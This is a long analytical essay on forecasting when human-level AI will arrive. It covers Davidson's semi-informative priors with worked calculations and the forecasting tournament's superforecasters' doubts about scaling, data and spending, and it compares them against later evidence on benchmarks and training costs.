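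Armstrong and Sotala studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, 62 by experts and 33 by non-experts, and reduced each to a single year. Dates 50 years apart were common. Of the expert predictions, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the non-expert predictions, and the 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala think the task is nearly the worst possible one for expert judgement, since nobody learns whether a prediction was right until decades later. They rejected the popular theory that predictors expect AI just in time to save them from dying, because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

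If experts say "about twenty years" whenever anyone asks, their dates carry little information and a forecaster should mostly ignore them, but that isn't a reason to expect AI later. Armstrong and Sotala conclude only that people should be much more uncertain about when AI will arrive, which makes both early and late dates more plausible.

The failed predictions are also less informative than they seem, because until AGI exists, a predicted date can be proven wrong only if it was too early. Someone who predicted in 1960 that AGI would arrive in 2150 may be much further off than Minsky, but nobody can know that yet. A list of failed AGI predictions would therefore contain only optimistic ones, even if half of all predictors were too pessimistic.

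It is also doubtful how far the record counts against models. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five cases, including Kurzweil's predictions and the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field. When Armstrong announced the paper, the lessons he listed included that experts are overconfident and that models are superior to expert judgement. The second lesson favours Cotra, who built a model and published its inputs. However, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) criticise a type of argument close to hers, in which AI arrives once computers match some property of the brain. They accept such an argument only if its author has shown that no new insight is needed, and they found that authors often skip this step.

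### Which record is the right one?

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster compares a new case with, and the base rate is how often the event happened in that class. Starting from a base rate can keep a forecaster from giving too much weight to the details of the new case. But AGI belongs to many reference classes. Past predictions of AGI suggest that current predictions are too early. Technologies that transformed the whole economy are rare, which also suggests a late date, but recent milestones in machine learning suggest an early one.

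Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the years forecast for AI tasks with the years systems first managed them, and some came early while others came late. Systems could write Python code for simple algorithms in 2021, five years before the forecast, and give good answers to open-ended questions four years early. Answering factual questions better than an expert came a year late. When the article was published, no machine could fold laundry as well as the best humans, which had been forecast for 2021. The early successes are mostly in language and code, and the Forecasting Research Institute has since described progress on AI benchmarks as faster than expected.

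In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews makes a related case from people's careers. A decade earlier, he knew of several people who had staked their careers on AI becoming hugely important. He thought it was a bad bet, and now thinks he was wrong. His examples are people who went on to become prominent in AI, so they are not a random sample of enthusiasts, and they were betting on AI's importance more than on a date.

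The recent milestones seem the better comparison for the advanced AI question, because most of its four tests are milestones of the same kind. Old predictions of AGI are more relevant to the closing survey, which asked about machines that can replace human workers altogether. The older predictions should therefore have delayed the superforecasters' date for the four tests less than their date for AGI, and they did put AGI later.

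### A worked example

The rationales include no calculation of a probability from the historical record. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, shows how one could be done. He asks what someone should believe knowing only that people have been trying to build AGI since 1956, how much effort they have put in, and that they have not succeeded.

Davidson treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Suppose that before the first trial the forecaster puts this chance at 1/*N*. After *n* years without success, the estimate for the next year is

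1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*)

The number of virtual successes, *v*, determines how strongly the forecaster holds the starting estimate. The forecaster reasons as if they had already seen *v* successes and *v*(*N* − 1) failures before 1956. After *n* real failures, the share of successes is *v*/(*vN* + *n*), which is the formula above. Davidson, who introduced the term "virtual successes" here, mostly uses *v* = 1, which makes the share 1/(*N* + *n*), so each failure adds one to the denominator.

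Davidson's central value for the first-year chance of AGI is 1/300. By the end of 2022 there had been 66 years without success, so the chance for 2023 is 1/366 and the chance of failure is 365/366. For 2024 the chance of failure is 366/367, and so on up to 412/413 for 2070. Multiplying these fractions cancels everything except 365/413, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2070 is 1 − 365/413, or about 12%. The same method reproduces Davidson's published figure of 4.2% by 2036, which he calculated from the end of 2020.

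This is close to the median superforecaster's 13% in the closing survey. It illustrates how a base rate can lead to a figure of that size, but it is not the forecasters' method. Some of them did know Davidson's results, which Team 341 quoted from a summary by Karnofsky as 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

The answer depends heavily on the first-year chance. Based on four reference classes, Davidson thinks anything from 1/1000 to 1/100 is reasonable, though he calls all the arguments fairly weak. That range gives about a 4% to 23% chance by 2070. The last column of the table applies the calculation above to each of his values.

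| Reference class | First-year chance Davidson draws from it | Chance of AGI by the end of 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 (conservative) to 1/50 (optimistic) | 12% to 29% |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Below 23%, or below 12% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 20% |
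| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 17% |

Davidson considers the first class the most informative and the conjectures the least. None of the four classes consists of recent machine learning milestones, because he deliberately leaves out evidence about how close researchers are to AGI. He lists this omission as a weakness and accepts that for some people such evidence is the most important.

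The decades of failure matter surprisingly little in this calculation. With a first-year chance of 1/300, a forecaster in 1956 would have given AGI a 14% chance of arriving within 48 years. After 66 years of failure, the chance for the next 48 years is 12%. Nearly all of the scepticism comes from the initial assumption that AGI is the sort of project that takes centuries. A forecaster who thought in 1956 that AGI had an even chance of arriving in the first year would have to lower the 48-year figure from 98% to 42% after the same 66 years. The record of failure is therefore strong evidence only against people who expected quick success.

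This kind of base rate also cannot explain the superforecasters' answer to the Bostrom question, where they gave AGI about a 75% chance by 2100. Counting years from 1956 with *v* = 1, even a 50% chance of success in the first year gives only 54% by 2100. Davidson's high-end estimate for 2100 is 35%. Superforecasters who gave 75% must have relied on something besides the number of years without success, presumably the progress they could see.

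### Counting compute instead of years

The example treats 1975 and 2018 as equally good chances to build AGI, although the inputs to research were very different in those years. Davidson reports that spending on the largest training runs rose more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. In his figures, the compute in the largest run grew by about 18 orders of magnitude between 1956 and 2020. At least three of those came from the growth in spending between 2012 and 2018, before counting cheaper chips.

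He therefore repeats the calculation with other units. In one version, a trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI. He assumes that a research field normally grows 4.3% a year and estimates that AI research grew about 11% a year, so AI goes through trials faster than a typical field. In the other version, a trial is a 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run. To convert between the two, he assumes that one doubling of research effort is equivalent to about five doublings of compute.

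| What counts as a trial | Chance of AGI by 2036, central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 4% | 1.5–9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 8% | 2–15% |
| 1% more compute in the largest training run | 15% | 2–25% |

Changing the unit explains only part of the rise from 4% to 15%. With the count still starting in 1956, the compute version gives 7% if the largest run in 2036 costs $100 million and 13% if it costs $100 billion. Davidson reaches 15% mainly by giving half the weight to a later starting point, on the grounds that AGI was hardly possible before computers could match the brain. A later start removes most of the failures from the count. Under the 1956 start, fast growth in compute adds future trials but also means that many more have already failed.

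Davidson gives the three versions equal weight, for an overall figure of 8% by 2036. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) puts the combined result at about 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100. Even with compute included, these figures are far below the 46% and 78% Cotra's model gives for the same years, because she estimates how much compute would be enough for AGI, whereas Davidson leaves that almost completely open.

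Whether to measure past efforts to build AGI in years or in compute depends on the compute models' second premise, that compute is what holds AGI back. A forecaster who accepts it should measure in compute, which makes recent years count for far more than earlier ones. A forecaster who thinks AGI needs a new idea has little reason to count a much larger training run as more than another year of trying, and can keep the probability of AGI by 2070 near 12%.

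## Why did they doubt that more compute would produce general ability?

Some members of several teams in the tournament believed that AGI needs a new idea. The rationales Hadshar quotes also include three related doubts: progress may level off, skill at separate tasks may not add up to one general system, and training data may run short.

### The breakthrough argument and the scaling hypothesis

Team 340 wrote that general AI would take "at least one and probably a few paradigm-shifts", and that it is extremely difficult to predict when a scientific breakthrough will come. Team 342 reported that some experts see fundamental limitations in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that underlies nearly all recent progress. These experts think neither more compute and data nor "relatively easy algorithmic improvements" will remove the limitations. Team 337 recorded the view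 that "The current AI research is a dead end for AGI." Some members of Team 341 thought researchers would first have to understand human mental processes much better.

These arguments contradict the compute models' premise that lack of compute is holding AGI back. But the teams made them in answering two questions about catastrophes caused by AI, where doubt about AGI is a reason to forecast a low risk. They were more tentative on the advanced AI question. Team 338 wrote that progress "may falter" if enlarging existing systems doesn't produce general problem-solving, and Team 344 said only that algorithmic breakthroughs might be needed.

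A breakthrough that nobody can predict could come next year, so this argument supports a late date only if the forecaster also thinks such breakthroughs are rare. The quoted rationales include no estimate of how rare they are.

The opposing view is the scaling hypothesis, which Team 343 described as the claim that AGI needs "no further theoretical breakthroughs". The team said the hypothesis's recent rise in popularity made early dates more credible, though popularity is weak evidence. Team 336 argued more convincingly that there probably are bottlenecks that compute and data cannot overcome in practice, but that this still "leaves a fair amount of probability for the alternative". It added that researchers need not overcome every bottleneck for Bostrom to announce AGI this century, and that most of its own members might be drastically underestimating near-term progress.

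### The bend that forecasters cannot see

Team 343 argued that earlier approaches to machine learning had expanded what computers could do and then reached their limits. Progress under each approach would follow an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens. While growth is still exponential, the team wrote, "it's impossible to determine where the inflection point will be".

The usual formula for an S-curve shows why. If *L* is the ceiling, *k* the growth rate and *t*₀ the year of the inflection, ability in year *t* is

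*y* = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Long before *t*₀, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and *y* is approximately *L*e^(−*kt*₀) × e^(*kt*). Early data therefore show the growth rate and the product *L*e^(−*kt*₀), but not *L* and *t*₀ separately, because a high ceiling with a late bend can give the same product as a low ceiling with an early one. Suppose a measure of ability is now about 1 and doubles every year. Raising its ceiling from 100 to 1,000 would change the present value by less than 1%, which ordinary noise would hide, but the curve would bend in ten years instead of just under seven.

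The mathematics is right, but it gives no reason to think that the ceiling lies below AGI. Two teams offered reasons to expect a slowdown. Team 343 compared AI with driverless cars, where the first 90% of the problem took about 10% of the work, and one member expected the last 5% of the way to AGI to be much harder than the first 95%. Team 337 thought that many recent results in materials science were "low-hanging fruit" and that progress would slow if the same was true in other fields. Both arguments are analogies, and neither team estimated when progress would slow.

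The S-curve argument mainly undermines the premise that forecasters can estimate how much compute AGI needs. It weakens Epoch's Direct Approach model more than Cotra's, because the scaling laws behind Epoch's estimate were fitted to training runs far smaller than the ones Epoch applies them to. Even if the laws hold, a model's usefulness could level off while its prediction error keeps falling.

### Four skills in one system

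Team 341 reported that some members thought generalising would be "much more difficult than expected". Most advances had come from large models and large datasets, and a system that is expert in one field and able to work in others might need more of both than current trends would supply. On this view, compute could still be the constraint, but AGI would need far more of it than compute-based models estimate. Team 343 cited the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that even the best systems are still highly specialised, and thought an adversarial Turing test would probably expose this.

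Other objections were about the question itself. Team 336 pointed out that probably nobody would set out to build a system with exactly these four abilities. They might first appear together as by-products of a much more powerful system, whose developers might not care about proving that it could play *Montezuma's Revenge*. Some of the delay until 2060 may therefore be time spent waiting for someone to run the tests. Team 338 expected question answering and programming to come first, with all four together much harder. If each test had an independent 70% chance of being passed by some year, the chance of passing all four would be only 24%. Improvements in general ability would help with every test, so the true figure would lie between 24% and 70%.

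Team 336 also gave the counterexample, Gato, which it said had "already shown that unified AI on diverse tasks is possible". Gato, presented in May 2022 by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, was a single network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. DeepMind trained it mainly to imitate recorded examples of these tasks, many of them produced by specialised systems. Gato therefore disproves the claim that one network cannot have many skills, but it is poor evidence that a network can learn a skill nobody has demonstrated to it.

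### Running out of data

Some teams argued that AI would lack training data. Team 341 made the broadest claim, that most problems will have no training data because "most human behavior is not yet digitized". Team 340 wrote that AI does well only in areas with large, reliable datasets. A narrower argument concerned text. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes it from the rationales on spending, where forecasters gave it as a reason to expect smaller training runs. Team 336 wrote that models with more than about 100 billion parameters "would not have enough data to optimally train". The team expected OpenAI's GPT-4, then unreleased, to be not much larger than DeepMind's Chinchilla.

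Chinchilla was a language model with 70 billion parameters that DeepMind described in March 2022. DeepMind's researchers had found that developers were making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. For a given amount of compute, the best results came from about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with *N* parameters needs

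tokens = 20*N*  and  training FLOP ≈ 6 × *N* × 20*N* = 120*N*²

At Team 336's limit of 100 billion parameters, this rule gives 2 trillion tokens and about 10²⁴ FLOP. Because compute rises with the square of the number of parameters and data rises only in proportion to it, a hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times as much text. At 10³¹ FLOP, the median of Cotra's short-horizon anchor, the rule gives nearly 6 quadrillion tokens, about 3,000 times as many as at Team 336's limit. Better algorithms would reduce both the FLOP actually used and the text needed, but a large gap would remain.

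If data runs out before compute does, compute is no longer what limits progress, and a forecast based on when enough compute becomes affordable will be too early. One forecaster on Team 340 thought the shortage would discourage larger text models for a while but doubted that it would last, because other kinds of data, such as video, could grow more.

### A missing breakthrough in a compute model

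Team 343 wrote that the biological anchors method assumes "no major further bottlenecks are lurking". That is nearly right, though Cotra assigns a 10% probability to all her anchors being far too low. A forecaster who thinks this probability should be higher can change the model in two ways.

One is to give the training requirements distribution a heavier upper tail, moving probability to amounts of compute far above the anchors. This suits someone who thinks current methods would work in principle but very wastefully. The other is to multiply the model's result by a separate probability that researchers have found the missing idea. If *A* is the chance that enough compute is affordable by a given year, *d* the chance that AGI needs a breakthrough, and *B* the chance that the breakthrough has come by then, the result is

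*A* × [(1 − *d*) + *d* × *B*]

The table extends the earlier invented example, in which the requirement lies between 10²⁶ and 10³⁶ FLOP and effective compute grows a thousandfold each decade, reaching 10²⁸ FLOP in 2030. The heavier-tail case moves 40% of the probability to the range from 10³⁶ to 10⁵⁶ FLOP. The breakthrough case has a 2% chance of success in each year after 2022.

| Assumption | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2060 | Approximate median |
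|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute is enough | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% | 2040 |
| Heavier upper tail | 12% | 30% | 48% | 62% | 2051 |
| 40% chance that AGI needs a breakthrough | 13% | 36% | 62% | 81% | 2046 |
| AGI certainly needs a breakthrough | 3% | 15% | 35% | 54% | 2057 |

With the heavier tail, the probability of AGI almost stops growing after the 2050s, because each further tenfold increase in compute adds only two percentage points. If AGI needs a breakthrough, the probability keeps rising as long as researchers keep looking for one. A 40% chance that AGI needs a breakthrough delays the median by only about six years. To get from these starting figures to a date like the superforecasters' 2060, a forecaster has to be nearly certain that current methods will fail, or think that breakthroughs are even rarer.

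Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that compute doesn't affect how soon researchers find new ideas. Researchers test ideas by running experiments, so cheaper compute should bring a breakthrough sooner. The table's last two rows are therefore somewhat too pessimistic.

FRI did not ask participants about the training requirements distribution, so no forecaster had to put a number on these doubts, and their size can only be inferred. With the superforecasters' own forecasts of spending, chips and algorithms as inputs, Cotra's model gives transformative AI a 35% chance by 2070, whereas the median superforecaster gave it 3.75%. Doubts about scaling probably account for only part of the gap, because the survey's definition of transformative AI also required explosive economic growth.

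### Which of the four tests can systems pass?

By 2026 AI systems could almost certainly pass the two tests that Team 338 expected first. They were already answering factual questions better than experts and writing code for simple algorithms when Asterisk compared forecasts with results. In August 2026 Cotra scored ten of her January forecasts in *Hurtling through 2026*, a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, and reported that by early March her forecast for software tasks was clearly too conservative. This evidence is indirect because none of it is a score on the APPS exercises. But those are interview questions, and AI systems now do far harder programming.

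Results on the Turing test are less clear and vary with the set-up. In a 2025 experiment described in IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, people talked for five minutes with both a person and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, then guessed which was human. They picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time, when a machine indistinguishable from a person would be picked half the time. In an online game reviewed in *Who are you?* (2026), more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model, and correctly identified 60% of the models. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a model passing the test in Finnish. It also mentions a version held among rock climbers, in which the model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about the physical side of climbing.

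None of these conversations came close to two hours. The XPT's test is also adversarial, which in Metaculus's question about strong AGI (as reproduced by Longterm Wiki) includes telling judges to ask difficult questions that favour the human. By the reasoning behind the Direct Approach model, a judge gains evidence with every word, so two hours of conversation would give about 24 times as much evidence as five minutes. Passing a five-minute test is therefore weak evidence that a model would pass a two-hour one. Ordinary experience with chatbots may not help judges much, though. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) reports that, among the 284 participants in the GPT-4.5 experiment, those who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were not consistently better at spotting the models.

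The remaining test is to learn *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. The player explores a pyramid of 24 rooms, avoiding traps. According to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), finishing the first level means visiting at least 15 rooms, collecting three of the four keys and saving two of them until near the end. This is hard for a program that learns by trial and error, because it gets little feedback until it has done many things in the right order. In *TopoExplore* (2026), two programs designed for exploration reached the last of the 24 rooms in about 60% of runs, typically after 42 or 43 million frames. At 60 frames a second, 100 hours is 21.6 million frames, so both programs took about twice the time allowed, though a player can finish the level without visiting every room.

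General-purpose models may now be better suited to this test than specialised programs. Cotra reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps, and that the company's Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in June in about 50 hours. However, there are many guides online to both games and to *Montezuma's Revenge*.

Systems have not publicly passed all four tests, but as Team 336 predicted, this may be due as much to developers' lack of interest as to the systems' lack of ability, because a developer gains little from a two-hour Turing test or a game released in 1984.

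### Benchmarks of general reasoning

Newer benchmarks try to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems, which is closer to what Team 341 doubted than any of the four tests. Early results on one of them, a set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI-2, gave the doubters an argument. A 2025 post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, called that score clear evidence that leading models have far less than human-level general intelligence, but added that a human-level score would not be evidence that they had reached it. Later models have scored far higher, so the second claim now matters more.

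The two claims don't fit together well. Before seeing the score, a forecaster's probability that a system is general should equal the average of the probabilities they would hold after a low score and after a high one, weighted by how likely each score is. If a low score would reduce the probability, a high score must raise it. Suppose a forecaster gives a system a 10% chance of being general and expects a low score with 95% probability. If a low score would reduce that chance to 8%, a high score must raise it to 48%. A sceptic can avoid this conclusion by arguing that developers have since trained their models on similar puzzles, but that claim needs its own evidence.

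Results from 2026 on learning new games are mixed. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) includes the game Dungeon, in which a player must remember rooms, keys, hazards and treasures over five attempts and improve an escape route. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, running in the company's own agent software, matched the best human's top score in an average of 2.3 attempts, whereas the human needed all five. Its average score was 94, against the human's 68. This is a single game, but its demands are much like those of *Montezuma's Revenge*.

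In *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026), by contrast, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved only about 30% of the hardest mazes and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash about 40%, even with twice the usual number of steps. The paper calls this "incomparable to humans", though the figures come from only a few runs. The models had only the rules and a list of their past moves and observations, whereas the Dungeon agents ran inside software designed to help a model carry out long tasks. If that software accounts for much of the difference, some of the ability that the scaling hypothesis expected from compute comes from engineering around the model.

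### Was reinforcement learning the missing breakthrough?

The largest change in method since the tournament was training language models to reason using reinforcement learning, a technique that is decades old. OpenAI announced its first such model, o1, in September 2024. During training, the model writes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics exercise. Training then makes the steps in successful attempts more likely, and the process repeats with new problems.

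If this counts as one of Team 340's paradigm shifts, the doubters were right that scaling alone was not enough, but wrong if they thought the next idea would take decades, since it came two years after the tournament. It also spread quickly. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published its method. That speed makes the idea look more like one of Team 342's easy algorithmic improvements than a new paradigm. The idea also does not meet Team 337's demand for something better than deep learning, since the models are still neural networks of the same kind.

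A compute model can include reinforcement learning only as a gain in algorithmic efficiency. If a system trained without it would have needed 100 times as much compute to solve the same problems, the gain is 100 and the compute model still works. If no amount of compute would have been enough, the gain is infinite and the older methods had no finite compute requirement. Nobody has run the experiment, which would be prohibitively expensive. Cotra suggested in 2020 that researchers might train models on short reasoning steps and chain them together, so she already considered this kind of improvement part of ordinary progress. That favours counting it as a refinement, though people who doubted scaling could fairly reply that she had named the missing idea without knowing whether it would work.

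### What became of the data shortage

Developers exceeded Team 336's limit of about 100 billion parameters in less than two years. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters, and reported training it on about 15 trillion tokens. That is 37 tokens per parameter, compared with the 20 in DeepMind's rule. Developers had found much more usable text than the team expected.

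Text is still finite, and 15 trillion tokens is far below the quadrillions in the calculation above. Reinforcement learning eases the shortage because the model produces its own training material, but this takes more compute and works only where a program or a person can tell a good attempt from a bad one. The Finnish Turing test is some evidence against Team 340's view that AI works only where data is plentiful. Models have seen far less Finnish than English and evidently carry over much of what they learned in other languages.

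The best current case for doubt is a revised version of Team 341's remark about undigitised behaviour. AI has advanced fastest in mathematics, programming and games, where answers are easy to check. Cotra reports that several systems got perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and that AI agents settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions. But she thinks it very clear that no system can organise a wedding for 100 guests, which requires reliability and judgement over months. She couldn't establish whether one could manage a child's birthday party. She concedes that she chose her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

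Cotra's compute model can account for this doubt through the effective horizon, which reflects how long each training example takes. If an AI had to learn to organise weddings by organising them, each example would take months, and the training compute required would be close to her long-horizon anchor of 10³⁸ FLOP, ten million times her short-horizon anchor. A forecaster could therefore accept both Team 341's argument and Cotra's model and expect AGI very late.

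The reply is that an AI may not have to practise each job, because skills learned on short, checkable tasks carry over to longer ones. In the Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra estimates that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted in January, and the general models that finished the Pokémon games had no special training for them. But most of her milestones are tasks with a clear result. Better evidence would be models improving at long, hard-to-check jobs, such as the wedding, while developers still trained them mostly on problems with checkable answers.

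## Why did they expect spending and chip prices to improve slowly?

The superforecasters also expected developers to acquire compute slowly. Three tournament questions correspond roughly to inputs of Cotra's model: the cost of the largest AI experiment, the price of computing and the efficiency of algorithms. Each was answered by 31 or 32 superforecasters. FRI's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares their answers with Cotra's numbers. It takes the starting levels from the 2024 forecasts and calculates the growth rates from the medians for 2024 and a later year, 2050 for spending and prices and 2030 for algorithms.

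| Input | Superforecasters' median (90% range) | Cotra | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $35 million by 2024 ($10–70 million) | $1 billion by 2025 | $40–50 million in 2022; about $400 million by mid-2026 |
| Years for that cost to double | 8.4 (6.7–11.2) | 2.5 | 0.7 to 1 |
| FLOP per dollar | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 (3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸) | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ in 2023 |
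| Years for the price of compute to halve | 4.1 (2.6–7.5) | 2.5 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Years for the compute requirement to halve | 1.6 (1.5–3.4) | 2 to 3.5 | 0.6 to 0.75 |

Nearly all the later estimates derive from Epoch AI's data, and most of them did not exist when the tournament closed in October 2022. The superforecasters expected slower growth than Cotra did in everything except algorithms. According to FRI, spending growth accounts for more of the difference in the model's output than any other input the superforecasters forecast.

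### How they forecast spending

According to Team 338, its low forecasts, including the team's median, came from applying "a modest multiplier" to what projects cost at the time. Members with high forecasts followed Cotra and assumed that spending would grow fast up to a limit set by company budgets or by the cost of past national megaprojects.

Several teams thought that the current cost was around $10 million and had been for years. Team 337 put DeepMind's 2017 game-playing program AlphaZero in the same range as Google's 2022 language model PaLM. The superforecasters' median forecasts rose from $10 million to $35 million by 2024, about $100 million by 2030 and about $300 million by 2050. The 2050 figure matches FRI's doubling time of 8.4 years (35 × 2^(26/8.4) ≈ 299).

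Each of these steps is roughly a tripling, but they cover two, six and twenty years, so the implied growth falls from 87% a year to 19% and then to under 6%. We would expect this pattern if people chose a plausible-looking multiple for each date without working out the annual rate it implied. However, these are group medians, so it is possible that no individual reasoned this way. FRI's single doubling time of 8.4 years hides the slowdown. At that steady rate, the largest run would cost only $57 million in 2030.

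The upper end of their range was low too. Applying the same arithmetic to the group's 95th percentiles gives about $1 billion for 2050, so the typical superforecaster thought there was about a 5% chance that any training run would cost more than that by then. Cotra expected a run to pass $1 billion by 2025.

Cotra estimated what a developer could afford if it had a strong reason to spend. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash. She thought a large company could also borrow 10–50% of its market value for the right project, which would add $100–500 billion. From this she concluded that by 2040 a company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on training a transformative model. She estimated that a whole project would cost two to ten times as much as the compute for its final run, which left about $100 billion for that run. Spending on the final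 run would have to double about every 2.3 years to grow from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040. As references for the later limit of 1% of GDP, she used the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7% of a year's GDP over five years, and the Apollo programme, which cost 3.6% over its four peak years.

Her calculation assumes that the developer already believes a transformative model is within reach. Forecasters who doubted that more compute would produce general ability had no reason to assume this, so their low spending forecasts partly reflect that doubt. If they had thought a $1 billion run would produce AGI, they would presumably have expected somebody to pay for one.

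### The reasons for low spending

The teams' main evidence was that an earlier trend had broken. OpenAI reported in 2018 that the compute used by the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. Team 341 calculated that, at that rate, the largest experiment of 2021 should have cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion, but GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had cost $4.6 million. If the trend continued to 2023 or 2024, a single run would cost $200 billion, more than the biggest companies' total budgets.

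This shows only that the trend could not last at that speed. An analysis with more data put the doubling time at about six months, and at that rate a run that cost $10 million in 2022 would cost $160 million by 2024. The teams rejected an impossible growth rate and then forecast hardly any growth, and they gave little reason in their rationales for passing over the rates in between.

Team 336 thought the period of easy money might be over, because Meta and Google were cutting costs. Cotra also wrote in her August 2022 update that the fall in technology shares made a billion-dollar training run by 2025 a little less likely. Some members of Team 340 suspected that companies had been spending for status and would soon spend more sensibly.

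Another argument was that training would get cheaper. Team 336 expected falling chip prices, better algorithms and the reuse of already trained models to offset the growing size of AI systems after 2030, so that costs would level off or even fall. This follows only if developers want a fixed level of ability and keep the savings. A developer competing with others is more likely to spend the savings on a larger training run. Since 2022, chips and algorithms have both improved faster than the superforecasters predicted, and the cost of the largest run has risen about tenfold.

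Other reasons had to do with the size of a single training run. Team 336 expected the shortage of text to keep models small. Team 340 thought developers might move to modular systems, whose parts are trained separately, so total spending could rise a good deal while each experiment stayed small. It also noted a general view that runs longer than a few months are unwise, which might limit what one run can cost. Team 339 wondered whether it would still make sense by 2050 to talk about a single experiment, since developers might improve long-lived models gradually.

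The rationales also include the arguments that proved more accurate. Team 343 wrote that more money would go into AI as it created more value, and Team 336 pointed to competition between wealthy companies. Team 337 raised the possibility of a government megaproject or a contest between the United States and China. One member of that team gave an extremely high forecast to allow for explosive economic growth driven by AI.

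These arguments had little effect on the medians. The tournament's experts started with much higher forecasts than the superforecasters and lowered them after discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs slightly. The experts' final median for 2024 was $60 million, further from the actual figure than their initial median.

### What the largest runs have cost

Epoch estimates that OpenAI spent about $50 million training GPT-4 in August 2022, two months before the tournament closed. If so, as Hadshar points out, the superforecasters' $35 million forecast for 2024 was already too low when they made it, although it was unclear at the time how much GPT-4 had cost. Costs had looked flat partly because of a delay in publication. Cotra allowed for this by forecasting the cost of runs when developers completed them, and guessed that the largest unreleased run was two to eight times as large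 as the largest published one. The XPT question also counted unreleased runs. Some forecasters noted that the most expensive experiments might not be public, but FRI lists this among the arguments they gave for lower forecasts. If their $35 million left such runs out, multiplying it by two to eight gives $70–280 million, and the top of that range is close to Cotra's conservative estimate of $300 million.

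The error in the starting level is smaller if training costs are counted differently. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), a study by Epoch researchers, counts the share of the hardware's value that the final run used up, plus energy. It puts GPT-4 at $40 million and Google's Gemini Ultra at $30 million, the two most expensive runs that companies had announced by then. By that measure, $35 million looks like a good guess.

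The superforecasters' growth rate was much further off. Epoch AI finds that the cost of the largest runs has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) gives a slightly faster rate for the largest models. In *The price of the frontier*, the writer Dror Poleg uses Epoch's database to show that the record cost of a run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 came out in 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars by July 2026. That is about a doubling every year, somewhat slower than Epoch's longer trend but more than eight times as fast as the superforecasters' rate.

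Epoch estimates that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, cost $400 million to train, ten times GPT-4's $40 million. A training run has therefore probably already passed the superforecasters' median for 2050, $300 million, about 25 years early. It has also passed $250 million, the top of their 90% range for 2030. The estimates are uncertain, and if GPT-4.5 actually cost a quarter less, it would have matched the 2050 median rather than passed it.

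The superforecasters who distrusted Cotra's near-term spending forecasts had some reason to. Her forecast of a $1 billion training run by 2025 was about two and a half times too high. No run in Poleg's chart has reached $1 billion, and Epoch projected in 2024 that the largest runs would pass it by 2027. The superforecasters' path gives around $40 million for 2025, which was about ten times too low. Cotra's earlier forecasts also look high. She expected a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million one by the end of 2021, which could only be right if companies had trained models they never announced.

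The result also depends on what counts as one experiment. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch, point out that before the final run, companies test ideas at smaller scales, generate synthetic data and train models they never release. The $400 million run was roughly 6% of OpenAI's 2024 compute bill of about $7 billion. That bill presumably also covers other models and the cost of serving customers, so 6% probably understates the run's share of its own project's cost. Even so, the comparison suggests that Cotra's ratio of two to ten between the cost of a project and that of its final run may be too low. It also supports Team 340's idea that total spending could grow much faster than the cost of any one experiment.

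### Chip prices and an outdated article

For the question on prices, forecasters estimated the lowest cost, in 2021 dollars, of one gigaFLOPS (a billion operations per second) on a widely used processor. FRI converted the median forecast for 2024 into 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, about a fifth of Cotra's figure for 2025.

Part of the gap comes from the wording of the question. The forecasters had to use a chip's retail price at release, whereas Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get, which she put at a factor of two to three. FRI thinks this explains most of the difference, but a further factor of about two to three remains unexplained.

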